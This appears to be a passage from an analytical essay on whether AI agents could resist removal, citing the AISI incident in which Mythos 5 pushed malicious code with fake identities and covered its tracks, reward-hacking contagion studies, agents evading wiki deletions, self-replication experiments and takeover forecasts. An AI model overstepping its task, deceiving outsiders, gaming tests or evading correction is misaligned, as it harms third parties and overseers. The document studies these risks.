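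## How good are current models at strategy?

The agents that deleted databases and sent false tips may have accepted correction because they had no reason to resist it, or because they lacked the skill. If they lacked the skill, anyone who gives such an agent wide access is relying on a weakness that may not last. The reassurance offered by the strategic view therefore depends on how bad current models are at strategy and how long they stay that way.

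### Why engineering can run ahead of strategy

Developers train a model partly by having it attempt tasks, grading the attempts and adjusting the model to do more of what scored well. An attempt to outlast an administrator is much harder to grade than code, which a computer can run against a set of tests in minutes.

Suppose learning a skill takes a million graded attempts, and the developer can run 10,000 at a time. If each attempt is a program that takes ten minutes to write and test, training takes about 17 hours. If each attempt is a six-month contest with a firm that wants the system gone, training takes 50 years, and the developer needs 10,000 firms willing to take part at once. The grades would also be less informative. A failed test often reveals a particular fault in a program, but a system that is removed after six months has made thousands of decisions, and it may be impossible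 to tell which one was responsible.

Lee (2024), in *The first AGI may be a good engineer but bad strategist*, makes a similar argument about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of the mental work people can. Lee says the only way to evaluate long-term wisdom is to let an agent make a decision, wait years and see whether its goals have advanced. Evolution did this with humans over hundreds of thousands of years. It selected for engineering much less strongly, because once somebody had invented the spear, everyone else could copy it. People may therefore be fairly good strategists but very inefficient engineers, much as they struggle to add two seven-digit numbers despite having tens of billions of neurons.

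Seth Herd, a commenter on the essay, objects that people learn wisdom mainly from stories about others who succeeded or failed, rather than by trying strategies and waiting for the result, and that an AI can study those stories too. Lee replies that people mostly pass on surprising stories and leave out details that don't suit them, so someone could study such stories for decades and become only a little wiser. Herd's point still seems important, since a language model can read far more about frauds and office politics than any person. But a payroll agent can't predict how one particular administrator will react from general knowledge of frauds.

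Developers can also shorten the wait by having other AI models play the people. A simulated administrator responds in seconds, so a contest that would last six months in a real firm might take an hour. The system would learn to beat simulated administrators, and how much of that skill carried over to real administrators would depend on how closely the simulated ones resembled them.

The evidence from early 2026 fits the idea that models are better at engineering than at strategy. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents at leading AI companies could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, in areas where progress is easy to verify. They did significantly worse on challenges that required strategic judgement, stealth or modelling adversaries. METR based this on six benchmarks, eight open-ended tasks and information from the companies about how they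 use agents internally.

### Office work and games

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, gave six models 11 tasks from its own staff's work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. It graded the results by the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of those standards on average. The models did better at clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis than at work that needed judgement.

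*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of the six newer models given the test in November met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. A model can score 82% without finishing any task to standard, because one serious fault is enough for an editor to send the work back. If a task had ten requirements and a model met each one 82% of the time, independently of the others, it would meet all ten about one time in seven.

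Some of the models' mistakes are more informative about their strategic ability than their scores are. In October, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and gave them too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities, although its own setup had caused them. In November, Hong found that models tended to rely on their first attempts and to prefer their own output to better human work. A payroll agent with these habits would be bad at recovering from setbacks because it might not notice them.

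This is only indirect evidence about strategy, since nobody at Epoch was trying to thwart the models. The test also leaves out some of what the models can do. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

Games are closer to a contest. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, say that the best models took six months to go from struggling at the strategy video game Slay the Spire to winning more than 90% of runs at its base difficulty. That is fast progress at planning under uncertainty, but the game's monsters follow fixed rules, and every run ends in a clear win or loss, which makes runs nearly as easy to grade as code.

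Models have done worse at improving through experience. Epoch's EBR-bench has them play a complex board game, Earthborne Rangers, repeatedly to see whether they learn from their mistakes. The July issue of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported little evidence that they did. This matters for lasting resistance because no training could cover every firm and administrator, so a system that stayed in one place for years would have to learn about its opponents as it went.

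### The July 2026 incident

The clearest example so far of a model working against people comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. AISI measures how useful a model could be to an attacker by asking it to find a protected piece of data on a simulated network. In July 2026 it ran one comparison 122 times with seven models. It gave the models open internet access, mainly so they could download tools, and switched off the filters developers use to prevent cyberattacks.

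According to AISI's *Incident Report*, in 10 of the runs an agent targeted real people and organisations outside the exercise. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, submitted the code and invented several identities to press a maintainer into approving it. When someone publicly challenged the submission, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity.

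The maintainer refused the code. A member of the public was also suspicious of it and opened it only in an isolated environment. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving one of the test systems, and within an hour staff had stopped every run and isolated the machines. AISI then worked with GitHub, which hosted the project, to remove what the agent had left there. It found no evidence of real-world harm, but said that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided and that this had depended on human vigilance.

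The unsanctioned behaviour had started on 25 July, so it went on for up to three days before AISI noticed. AISI attributes the delay to its own lack of monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. Breaking the rules didn't help Mythos 5 with its task. According to a reader's summary of the technical report, in the comments on Schneier on Security's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), the model never found the protected data in a run where it overstepped.

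### Strategy or persistence on a task

The agents attempted something under each of the five headings that make up the case for lasting resistance.

| Skill | What the agents did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting opponents | Used invented identities to sway a maintainer | The maintainer refused |
| Concealment | Edited earlier activity to look harmless | AISI's monitoring flagged the data transfers |
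| Resources | Created online accounts | AISI and GitHub removed what was left behind |
| Allies | Offered to work with other agents on the same challenge | Later agents reused the accounts |
| Recovery | Considered a new identity after the public challenge | AISI ended the run |

This is far more than the PocketOS or Replit agents tried, but AISI concluded that the agent did it all to solve the challenge it had been set. In some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed, but it also overstepped in runs where it had the instructions it needed. None of the agents tried to break out of their test machines or attack AISI's own systems, and AISI does not report any attempt to stop staff from ending the runs. Mythos 5 deceived an outsider to get to the answer, which is different from resisting the people who could correct it.

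METR also found that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete them or to make it look as if they had. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) at AISI later tried to find out what the model had understood. They went back to the moment before Mythos 5 submitted the code and edited the summary it was working from. They added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person who had nothing to do with the test. They then let the model continue in a simulation, and separately asked it whether an attack would be acceptable.

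After about four additions, Mythos 5 more often than not described an attack as harmful and out of scope. But its behaviour didn't change, and with all 16 additions it still continued the attack every time. When Järviniemi and colleagues also added an instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

A capable strategist would want to know whether its target was real, if only because a real maintainer can become suspicious and warn other people. Mythos 5 often decided on poor grounds that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it cited the fact that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although a human programmer who uses such an assistant might well keep one. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of invalid justification, all favouring the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They call this motivated reasoning, and think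 the motive was probably to complete the task.

That looks more like persistence than strategy, because the model seems to have adjusted its picture of the opponent to suit its plan. But the experiment is mainly evidence about alignment, since a skilled strategist indifferent to harm might also have carried on after learning that the maintainer was real.

Persistence is still dangerous. A system that keeps trying different routes needs less foresight, since it only has to recognise an opening when it finds one. Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios similar to the incident, and recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider:

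| Developer | Model | Runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |

When Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not complete an attack, the main reason they gave in their written reasoning was a practical obstacle. The other five mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. The first three might therefore attack more often with wider access, even GPT-5.5, which scored zero. This supports part of the access view, since access can determine how far a persistent model gets. It doesn't show that such a model could keep its access once people wanted to revoke it.

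### Stealth and recognising tests

The Gemini models that Google DeepMind tested for stealth and situational awareness in 2025 did badly. Newer models seem much better at one part of situational awareness, recognising that they are being tested. In the 100 scenarios, Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs, but when Järviniemi and colleagues asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified an alignment test 45% of the time. More recent Claude models showed much higher awareness and attacked far less.

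They may have behaved better because they are better aligned or because they suspected a test. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot tell which. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its attacks may be weaker evidence of what it would do on the real internet.

Recognising a test takes much less skill than outlasting an administrator over six years. But this ability makes the strategic view harder to check, because a system that recognised a test of its strategic competence could do badly on purpose. A low score on a test of concealment is therefore better evidence of inability in an older model that rarely suspected it was being tested than in a newer one that often does.

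The best evidence about stealth in real workplaces comes from AI companies, where agents already do a significant amount of engineering. METR concluded that such agents could plausibly have started a small operation without permission in early 2026, but could not have kept it running if the company had made a determined effort to shut it down. That is roughly what the strategic view predicts for systems that are better at engineering than at strategy. However, these companies know a lot about AI and would have made the problem a high priority. A 400-person firm with one administrator would be easier to resist.

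### How soon the limit may lift

Paul Christiano, who in 2019 described how institutions chase measurable goals, recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years (quoted in Wells 2026, *Driverless*). By a takeover he meant that AI systems would be pursuing goals and making the decisions that matter, and that people would be no more able to stop them than a private citizen could stop the US military.

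He put the risk for the next year at about 10%, as reported by Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. In an interview introduced by Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, he gave a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, AI powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. If a takeover requires such a system and both figures cover the same period, then

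chance of takeover given such a system ≈ 0.10 / 0.33 ≈ 0.30

So on his own numbers, such a system would probably not take over within the year even if somebody built it.

Christiano warns of an AI that is an excellent strategist. In a lecture covered by Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, he said it could recruit human allies and play people with conflicting goals off against each other. If a government tried to shut it down, it could create so much confusion that people in the street would not know whether to blame the AI, the government or a technology company. His warning is therefore consistent with the claim that lasting resistance needs strategic skill, which he expects AI to acquire soon.

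He also disputes that slow contests with people will hold training back. According to Patel, he thinks even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could gain abilities that would leave people very little chance of competing with or controlling it. If he is right, training doesn't need the 50 years of six-month contests. He would be wrong, or at least early, if skills learned from simulations and checkable tasks transferred badly to real opponents.

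Lee suggests two ways around the limit that would not require the first system to be a good strategist. An AI that was brilliant at engineering but had poor judgement could build a second AI that was better at strategy, and might misalign it by mistake. The first AI might also design machines that copy themselves, which might need very little strategy to succeed. The second idea is very speculative, but the first has become more plausible since Lee wrote in 2024, because AI agents now help engineer new AI systems.

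In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended ones. They still expect capabilities to improve quickly. But if strategy belongs with the open-ended tasks, it could fall further behind coding even as models improve overall.

Epoch's results could support either side. Anthropic's best model rose from 65% in the October results to 82% in November, while OpenAI's stayed at 65%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the newest models do substantially better than their predecessors on the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often AI can complete real freelance projects to a standard a client would accept. Both tests measure productive capability more than strategic competence. They show that firms will have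 more reason to keep these systems, but they are much weaker evidence about when the systems will be able to resist removal. Testing that directly would require long trials in which people really tried to remove a system, and such trials are as slow and expensive for testing as they are for training.

The firm with the payroll agent might not notice when the agent became much better at strategy. If the agent runs on a general-purpose model, the model's maker can replace it in an ordinary update, and the new model will have the same mailbox, bank connection and permission to delete backups that the firm granted when the agent was much weaker at strategy.

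## Can copying and numbers replace strategy?

A self-copying program may not need to outwit anyone, because administrators can remove copies only from machines they control. Some of these programs have lasted for years without predicting anything, so they are the best counterexample to the claim that lasting resistance needs strategic skill.

### Two computer worms

A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another over a network. Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released one of the earliest on 2 November 1988. It got into Unix machines through security holes in common network programs and by guessing weak passwords. Clifford Stoll, a systems administrator who helped fight it, counted two thousand infected computers within fifteen hours. (The usual figure is 6,000, but the programmer Paul Graham says someone got it by guessing that the internet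 had 60,000 computers and that the worm had infected a tenth of them.)

Morris supplied the worm's only foresight. He considered making it leave any computer that reported already having a copy, but he expected administrators to fake that report, so he had the worm copy itself anyway 14% of the time. Machines accumulated copies until they were too slow to use. Cleaning one often took two days, and regional networks disconnected from the main US network to avoid reinfection. The outbreak was over within days.

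Conficker lasted much longer. It appeared in November 2008 and spread through a hole in Windows that Microsoft had patched the month before. In January 2009, about a third of machines still lacked the patch, and estimates of the number infected ranged from 9 million to 15 million. Conficker switched off Windows updates and antivirus programs, and every day it tried 250 web addresses where its creators might have left new instructions. When an industry group began blocking those addresses, the creators raised the number to 50,000. The group still cut them off from most of the infected machines. Both sides were planning and reacting, so Conficker's first months fit the strategic view fairly well.

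Its later years don't. Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, studied what happened once the authors had abandoned it. Nearly a million machines still had the worm after six years. In the median country, the number declined roughly like this:

infected machines = peak × e^(−0.009 × weeks since the peak)

That is a fall of 37% a year, or a halving every 77 weeks. At that rate, a million infections would take almost 30 years to fall to one. The actual decline may have been slower. The formula predicts about 100,000 infections by 2019, but one estimate for that year was 500,000.

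The abandoned Conficker worm still had its built-in defences, but nobody was adapting them. It survived mainly because its copies were on machines with different owners, most of whom had little reason to act. Several countries set up centres to help internet providers warn infected customers, but Asghari and colleagues found that these had no visible effect on the rate of decline. Two North American providers said that some customers ignored repeated warnings and others were reinfected soon after removing the worm. In many countries Conficker even disappeared more slowly than the old versions of Windows it ran on, so its victims were slower than average to replace their computers.

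In Gruetzemacher's terms, the industry group had contained Conficker without neutralising it. The worm could do little harm by itself, but the machines remained vulnerable to other attackers.

### Can a language model copy itself?

Copying a language model means moving its weights (the numbers that training produces) to a computer powerful enough to run them and starting it there. *RepliBench* (2025), a set of tests from the UK AI Security Institute, measured the necessary skills separately: obtaining resources, obtaining the weights, setting up the copy and keeping it running. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, succeeded more than half the time on 15 of 20 kinds of task when it had ten attempts at each. *RepliBench* did not test whether a model could complete the whole sequence.

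*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) calls the evidence on autonomous replication speculative. It counts *RepliBench* as weak evidence against models' ability to replicate autonomously, and another 2025 study as weak evidence for it. In neither study did a model keep copying itself without help while also acquiring resources and evading detection.

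*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing the whole sequence. Its agents had to break into a deliberately vulnerable server, copy a model onto it and get the copy to answer questions. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6% of the runs in which it did not refuse, and Claude Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 81%. Both copied the weights of Qwen, a model anyone can download, because they had no access to their own. A small version of Qwen copied itself in 33% of runs. In a separate demonstration, it spread from one machine to three others in turn, across three continents, in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human input after the first instruction.

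The servers were much easier targets than most real ones. Each had a simple security hole, no defences and login details that the agent could find once inside. Air and colleagues also told the agents which server to attack. Outside the laboratory, an agent would have to find vulnerable machines with suitable processors, and the researchers think this search is probably the main obstacle.

Even so, these results are some evidence against the strategic view, because the agents needed engineering skill far more than strategic skill. They had to find a fault, move some large files and get software working, all steps that a computer can check. Models are improving quickly at this sort of work. Lee's suggestion that self-copying machines might need very little strategy looks less speculative than it did in 2024.

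Models don't seem to be trying to replicate unprompted. According to Air and colleagues, the UK institute found that success on replication tasks rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, but it saw no spontaneous attempts. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, outside experts were more worried about criminals who use AI agents. A criminal could supply the planning that the model lacks, as Conficker's creators did for their worm.

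### Size, cost and the off switch

A language model is much easier to stop than a worm. Conficker could travel on a USB stick and ran on any vulnerable Windows computer. The larger Qwen model takes up about 119 gigabytes and needs two specialised processors that cost $5 to $8 an hour to rent. An owner might overlook a small hidden program for years, but would probably notice a bill for more than $40,000 a year. Moving that much data and keeping the processors busy also leave signs, though these are harder to spot at a company that runs AI models all day.

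Most of the strongest models also have an off switch that worms lack. Claude and GPT run on servers that their makers control or rent. An agent on somebody's laptop sends text to one of those servers and waits for an answer, so if the company closes the account, the program on the laptop can do nothing.

Downloadable weights remove that switch, because a copy of Qwen on a stranger's server works without any help from the company that trained it. *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm* (Mogensen, 2026) describes a laboratory worm that runs on such a model. Its makers kept the worm inside an isolated virtual network. Smaller models also reduce the cost. Air and colleagues' most successful version of Qwen needs one processor, which costs $1 to $2 an hour. *Anthropic Warns "AI Worms" Will Infect Your Smart Home Devices* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic ran a small model across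 15 smart TV boxes with 4 gigabytes of memory each. A worm like that would spread slowly, but the owner of a TV box is even less likely to look for it than the owner of an old PC.

Ordinary agents spread across many owners' machines are already a problem. In early 2026 an attacker tampered with a coding tool so that it also installed OpenClaw, the program behind Summer Yue's lost emails. Lemmer-Webber (2026) reports in *The first AI agent worm is months away, if that* that OpenClaw reached about 4,000 users' machines before anyone noticed. The attacker apparently gave these agents no tasks, and they did not copy themselves. Lemmer-Webber has no doubt that many were still running without their owners' knowledge, which is plausible but hard to check.

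### Text that spreads between agents

An agent can also influence other agents without copying any weights, by writing something that they read and pass on. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah et al., 2026) tested this by giving one of six coding agents a belief and an urge to spread it. The beliefs ranged from a love of whales to AI's supremacy over people. A team of Claude Haiku 4.5 agents soon neglected its coding to plan a whale translation project. The same model was immune to AI supremacy, but Gemini 3 Flash was not, and some of its agents wrote scripts to keep the message in place.

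Papadopoulos and colleagues also passed messages along chains of agents that lost their memory after every conversation and kept only their files. The messages often changed. One started as a declaration of AI's superior judgement and, several agents later, had become an offer to write some monitoring scripts. It still spread just as well, but the original goal was mostly gone. Some messages avoided this by including an instruction to copy them word for word. Adding a one-paragraph warning to an agent's instructions made it almost completely immune. Papadopoulos and colleagues call the risk "real but currently limited", which seems right as long as such a short warning works.

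OpenAI has also found text that gets AI agents to copy it. Cross (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* that agents in a simulation copied hidden instructions into their own emails and files, with no effect outside the simulation.

极客公园's *互联网最古老的恐惧，被AI复活了* (2026), a Chinese article retelling a Reuters investigation, describes more than 15,000 edits that OpenAI's agents made to a real German wiki for programmers. The agents used it to post tips on cheating at their tasks and getting round OpenAI's restrictions. When the site's administrators began deleting the pages in June 2026, agents made backups. One noticed that the pages were being deleted in alphabetical order and directed readers to a page whose name began with ZZZ.

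That agent predicted what its correctors would do next and prepared for it, which is strategy on a small scale. But it protected only some notes. OpenAI could still have stopped the agents, and the administrators could have started again from Z.

### Cheating without a plan

Bad conduct can spread even when no agent is trying to spread it. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. The agents had to solve programming problems with one faulty test, which correct code could not pass. An agent could honestly fail the test or report it, or it could cheat by writing code that produced the wrong answer needed to pass, which its instructions prohibited.

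When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of everyone's submissions, 94% cheated after seeing the system accept a teammate's cheat, compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work. When an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 34% of the agents who then saw them still cheated.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each. Each agent could see the work of six neighbours. After one round 11% of the other agents were cheating, and three rounds later 30% were. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When honest agents posted warnings, the final share of cheaters was only 12%.

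The habit spread through these networks without any agent needing a plan, but it didn't last. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In a smaller experiment, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on the next problem if they stayed in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that hadn't seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%, so most of the effect had gone.

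The results also depend on the model. Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat. The study measures how a fault spreads but not whether the agents resist correction, because nobody tried to shut them down.

It does suggest one way correction could fail. Suppose the payroll agents at 5,000 firms share a record of how they resolved past discrepancies, and the record marks deleted files as "resolved". A firm that replaces its agent with a fresh copy might see the deletions start again as soon as the new agent reads the record. Correcting the record should help, but perhaps not enough. When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, cheating fell only from 96% to 68%.

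### Chess with missing pieces

The blogger titotal used chess to examine how far resources can make up for a lack of skill, having a strong engine start with fewer pieces than a much weaker player. The engine beats any human from the normal starting position, but with only a king and three pawns it would have almost no chance against a decent amateur. Titotal concluded that a clever AI would not obviously defeat people who had far more resources.

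A mediocre AI with wide access might likewise beat a cleverer opponent, as a weaker chess player can with extra pieces, but it has to know how to use that advantage. Someone who moved pieces at random would not get far even with an extra queen. Similarly, an agent that doesn't understand removal as a threat would not use its extra accounts to prevent it.

The chess analogy fails in several ways. Both chess players know they are playing and can see the whole board, whereas a firm may not know that an agent has spare copies. A chess player can gain a piece only by getting a pawn to the far side, but a self-copying system can keep adding copies as long as it finds machines, and people can call in help. Winning one game also decides little. A reader of titotal's essay objected that people might stop a weak system thousands of times and still lose to the first one with enough skill and resources.

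Unlike a chess player's pieces, an AI's copies may not all serve the same plan. The blogger yrimon argues in *Weak AGIs Kill Us First* that copies of a model will act together only if they share a goal that stays the same whoever they work for. If their behaviour depends mostly on their instructions, people could use some copies to guard against the others. The 300 million copies Karnofsky describes would then be far less dangerous.

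### Nuisance and growth

Whether a self-copying system grows or dies out depends on how many new copies each copy makes before someone removes it:

new copies per copy = successful copies per week × weeks until removal

A population of copies grows if each copy produces more than one new copy on average before it is removed. Otherwise the population can shrink, though it may take decades to disappear. If there were few new Conficker infections after the worm's peak, the average infection lasted about 111 weeks, so each copy would have needed to infect only one more machine every two years to keep the numbers level. It spread more slowly than that because most of the machines it could infect already had it or had been patched.

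That makes the abandoned Conficker a lasting nuisance. It outlived sustained efforts to remove it, so its resistance was lasting in the literal sense, but it was shrinking and could not respond to anything people did. An AI system could probably persist in the same way without much strategic skill if its weights were downloadable and its copies ran on machines that nobody checked. This refutes the simpler claim that people always get rid of weak systems, but not the testable version of the strategic view, since an ordinary program without goals has already lasted just as long.

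Resistance that grows is much harder, because people respond to it. They patch security holes, which reduces the first number in the formula, and search for copies, which reduces the second. To keep the result above 1 for years, a system has to keep finding new ways to spread. In December 2008, Conficker's creators released an update that let the worm also spread through USB sticks and shared folders. After they abandoned it, nobody added new ways to spread, and the worm eventually ran out of new machines to infect.

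A language model might be able to adapt without help from its developers, and perhaps without much foresight. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 467*, quotes a study of AI worms in which other copies retried the machines that had resisted the first attempt, each reasoning through the problem from scratch until one succeeded. So far, researchers have seen AI systems do this only on test networks, where no one was patching machines or hunting for copies.

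For the payroll agent, a lasting nuisance is the more realistic worry. If each of the 5,000 firms ran its own copy on downloadable weights, and they removed it as fast as people removed Conficker, about 300 firms would still be running it after six years. The true number should be lower, since people complain about wrong wages much sooner than about a worm they can't see.

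## Who keeps a faulty system running?

A firm that still has the payroll agent after six years may have overlooked it, as the owners of old PCs overlooked Conficker. But some organisations have kept faulty programs running for years while people the programs harmed complained, sued and in some cases went to prison.

The substitution test, which compares an AI system with an equally useful program without goals or plans, can be written as a subtraction:

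time the AI adds = time people took to remove it − time they would have taken to remove the ordinary program

If a firm takes six years to remove the payroll agent, and would have taken as long to remove ordinary payroll software with the same faults, the agent has not added to the delay. If the firm would have removed the ordinary software in two years, the usual causes of delay don't explain the other four, and the agent's conduct is the obvious thing to investigate.

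The firm had only one payroll system, so an investigator can't observe the second number and has to estimate it from similar cases. Two government scandals, Horizon in Britain and Robodebt in Australia, are useful because both involved ordinary software that couldn't plan. They are extreme cases, since most organisations patch or replace faulty software without a public inquiry. They therefore help show how long institutions can keep a bad program, but are a poor guide to the usual duration.

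### Horizon

The Post Office, which the British government owns, began installing the Horizon accounting system in its branches in 1999. The Japanese technology company Fujitsu supplied it through a British subsidiary. The Post Office held sub-postmasters, the self-employed people who run most branches, responsible when Horizon showed shortfalls they couldn't explain. Some paid the missing money from their savings. The Post Office prosecuted others for theft, fraud or false accounting, so it was the supposed victim, the investigator and the prosecutor in the same cases.

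Many of the shortfalls existed only in Horizon, and Fujitsu's internal documents recorded bugs from the system's early years. Alan Bates, a sub-postmaster in north Wales, reported problems in 2000 and refused to accept the losses. The Post Office ended his contract in 2003. Lee Castleton, who had no lawyer, argued in the High Court that Horizon had produced his shortfall of about £25,000. In 2007 the judge ordered him to pay that amount and £321,000 in costs.

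The law made these cases hard for defendants to win. Until 1999, prosecutors in England and Wales who relied on computer evidence had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that rule just as Horizon was arriving in branches. Courts went back to presuming that a computer had worked unless someone produced evidence that it hadn't, and in these cases the Post Office and Fujitsu held most of the evidence.

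That presumption can be dangerous even when the program is almost always right. Suppose 12,000 branches each close their accounts once a month, and the program wrongly reports a shortfall in one of every 10,000 sets of accounts. That makes about 14 false shortfalls a year. If 20 sub-postmasters a year steal, then about 40% of the sub-postmasters with reported shortfalls are innocent, even though the program is 99.99% accurate.

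In 2012 the Post Office hired independent investigators, who reported defects in Horizon the next year. The Post Office stopped most of its prosecutions and ended the investigators' work in 2015, but it kept defending Horizon. A group of 555 sub-postmasters took the Post Office to court. In December 2019 the judge, Peter Fraser, accused the Post Office of "institutional obstinacy". Computer Weekly quotes him calling its position "the 21st century equivalent of maintaining that the Earth is flat".

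According to Henderson Chambers' *High Court critical of approach to evidence in Post Office litigation* (2020), the court found the Post Office's Horizon software "not remotely robust" from 2000 to 2010, slightly better in the following years and better again from 2017. So engineers had improved it long before the Post Office admitted what the earlier versions had done.

Overturning the convictions took longer still. Courts had convicted more than 900 people in cases that involved Horizon, about 700 of them in prosecutions by the Post Office itself. By early 2024, appeal judges had overturned about 100 convictions in just over three years. At that rate, the rest would have taken another 25 years. In May 2024, after a television drama revived public anger, Parliament passed an Act that quashed the convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland all at once. Scotland passed its own law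 soon afterwards.

The government set up a public inquiry in 2020. The inquiry heard 298 witnesses over 226 days, according to Hodge Jones & Allen's *Volume 1 of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's Report*, and published its first volume in July 2025. Morning Star's *Post Office Horizon scandal* (2025) reports the inquiry's conclusion that several senior people had known about Horizon's bugs but "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". The inquiry also found that the scandal may have led to more than 13 suicides.

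Nineteen years passed between Bates's first complaint and the judgment, though Horizon did nothing to stop anyone from correcting the errors it caused. In 2025 the Post Office was still running a later version of the program because its attempts to build a replacement had gone badly.

### Robodebt

Australian welfare staff used to make further enquiries when somebody's benefit claims didn't match their tax records. Robodebt, which began in July 2015, automated the comparison and largely dropped those enquiries. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax records often contained only a total for the year. The program therefore spread the total evenly:

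assumed income per fortnight = income for the year / 26

Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and spends the other half on benefits, correctly reporting no income. The program spreads her $26,000 evenly over the year, at $1,000 a fortnight. If each dollar of earnings reduces her benefit by 50 cents, it calculates a debt of $500 for each of her 13 fortnights on benefits, or $6,500, when she owes nothing. She then has to disprove the debt, possibly with payslips several years old.

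Lawyers in the social services department had advised in late 2014, before the scheme started, that averaging income this way was inconsistent with the law, but the government went ahead. From 2017, a tribunal that reviews government decisions repeatedly ruled against averaging. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that the scheme stayed in place despite many such rulings and several official inquiries.

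Each tribunal ruling settled only one person's debt. The government generally didn't appeal, so no higher court had to decide whether the method was lawful, and the government could keep sending notices to everyone else. Losing these cases cost it little. ifa's *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme 'cruel and crude'* gives the total as $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. If 1% of them had gone to the tribunal with average debts and all had won, the government would have lost about $17 million and still been claiming the other 99%.

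In 2019 one recipient took her case to the Federal Court. That November the government conceded that her debt was unlawful and stopped raising debts by averaging alone. The next year it settled a class action and reduced every debt that relied on averaging to zero, and the prime minister apologised, according to a summary by APRA (2024), Australia's financial regulator.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) examined the checks that might have ended the scheme but "did not or could not": the government's lawyers, the tribunal, the Ombudsman and the Information Commissioner. In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Albanese quotes its overall finding that Robodebt was "neither fair nor legal".

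Unlike Horizon, the program worked as its designers intended. Its users were the officials who wanted the debts collected, so it wasn't misaligned in the sense of doing something its users would reject. The people who did reject it had no authority to switch it off. Almost five years passed between the lawyers' advice and the end of the scheme, and a payroll agent could last that long without any skill at resisting removal.

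### GPT-4o

OpenAI tried to withdraw GPT-4o, the model behind its ChatGPT chatbot, twice in 2025. The first attempt took days and the second took six months.

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made the model much more sycophantic, meaning too eager to flatter and agree. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the model validating users' doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. OpenAI began restoring an earlier version on 28 April.

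The fault came from training that, The Decoder (2025) reports, gave too much weight to users' immediate "thumbs up" ratings. Some testers thought the model seemed slightly off before its release. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that OpenAI launched it anyway because it did well in trials comparing it with the old version on real users. As with the payroll agent's count of open discrepancies, the fault improved the measure people were using to check for faults.

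Complaints were strong enough that OpenAI decided quickly, and it had the earlier version ready to restore. The update was only three days old, so few people could have become attached to it.

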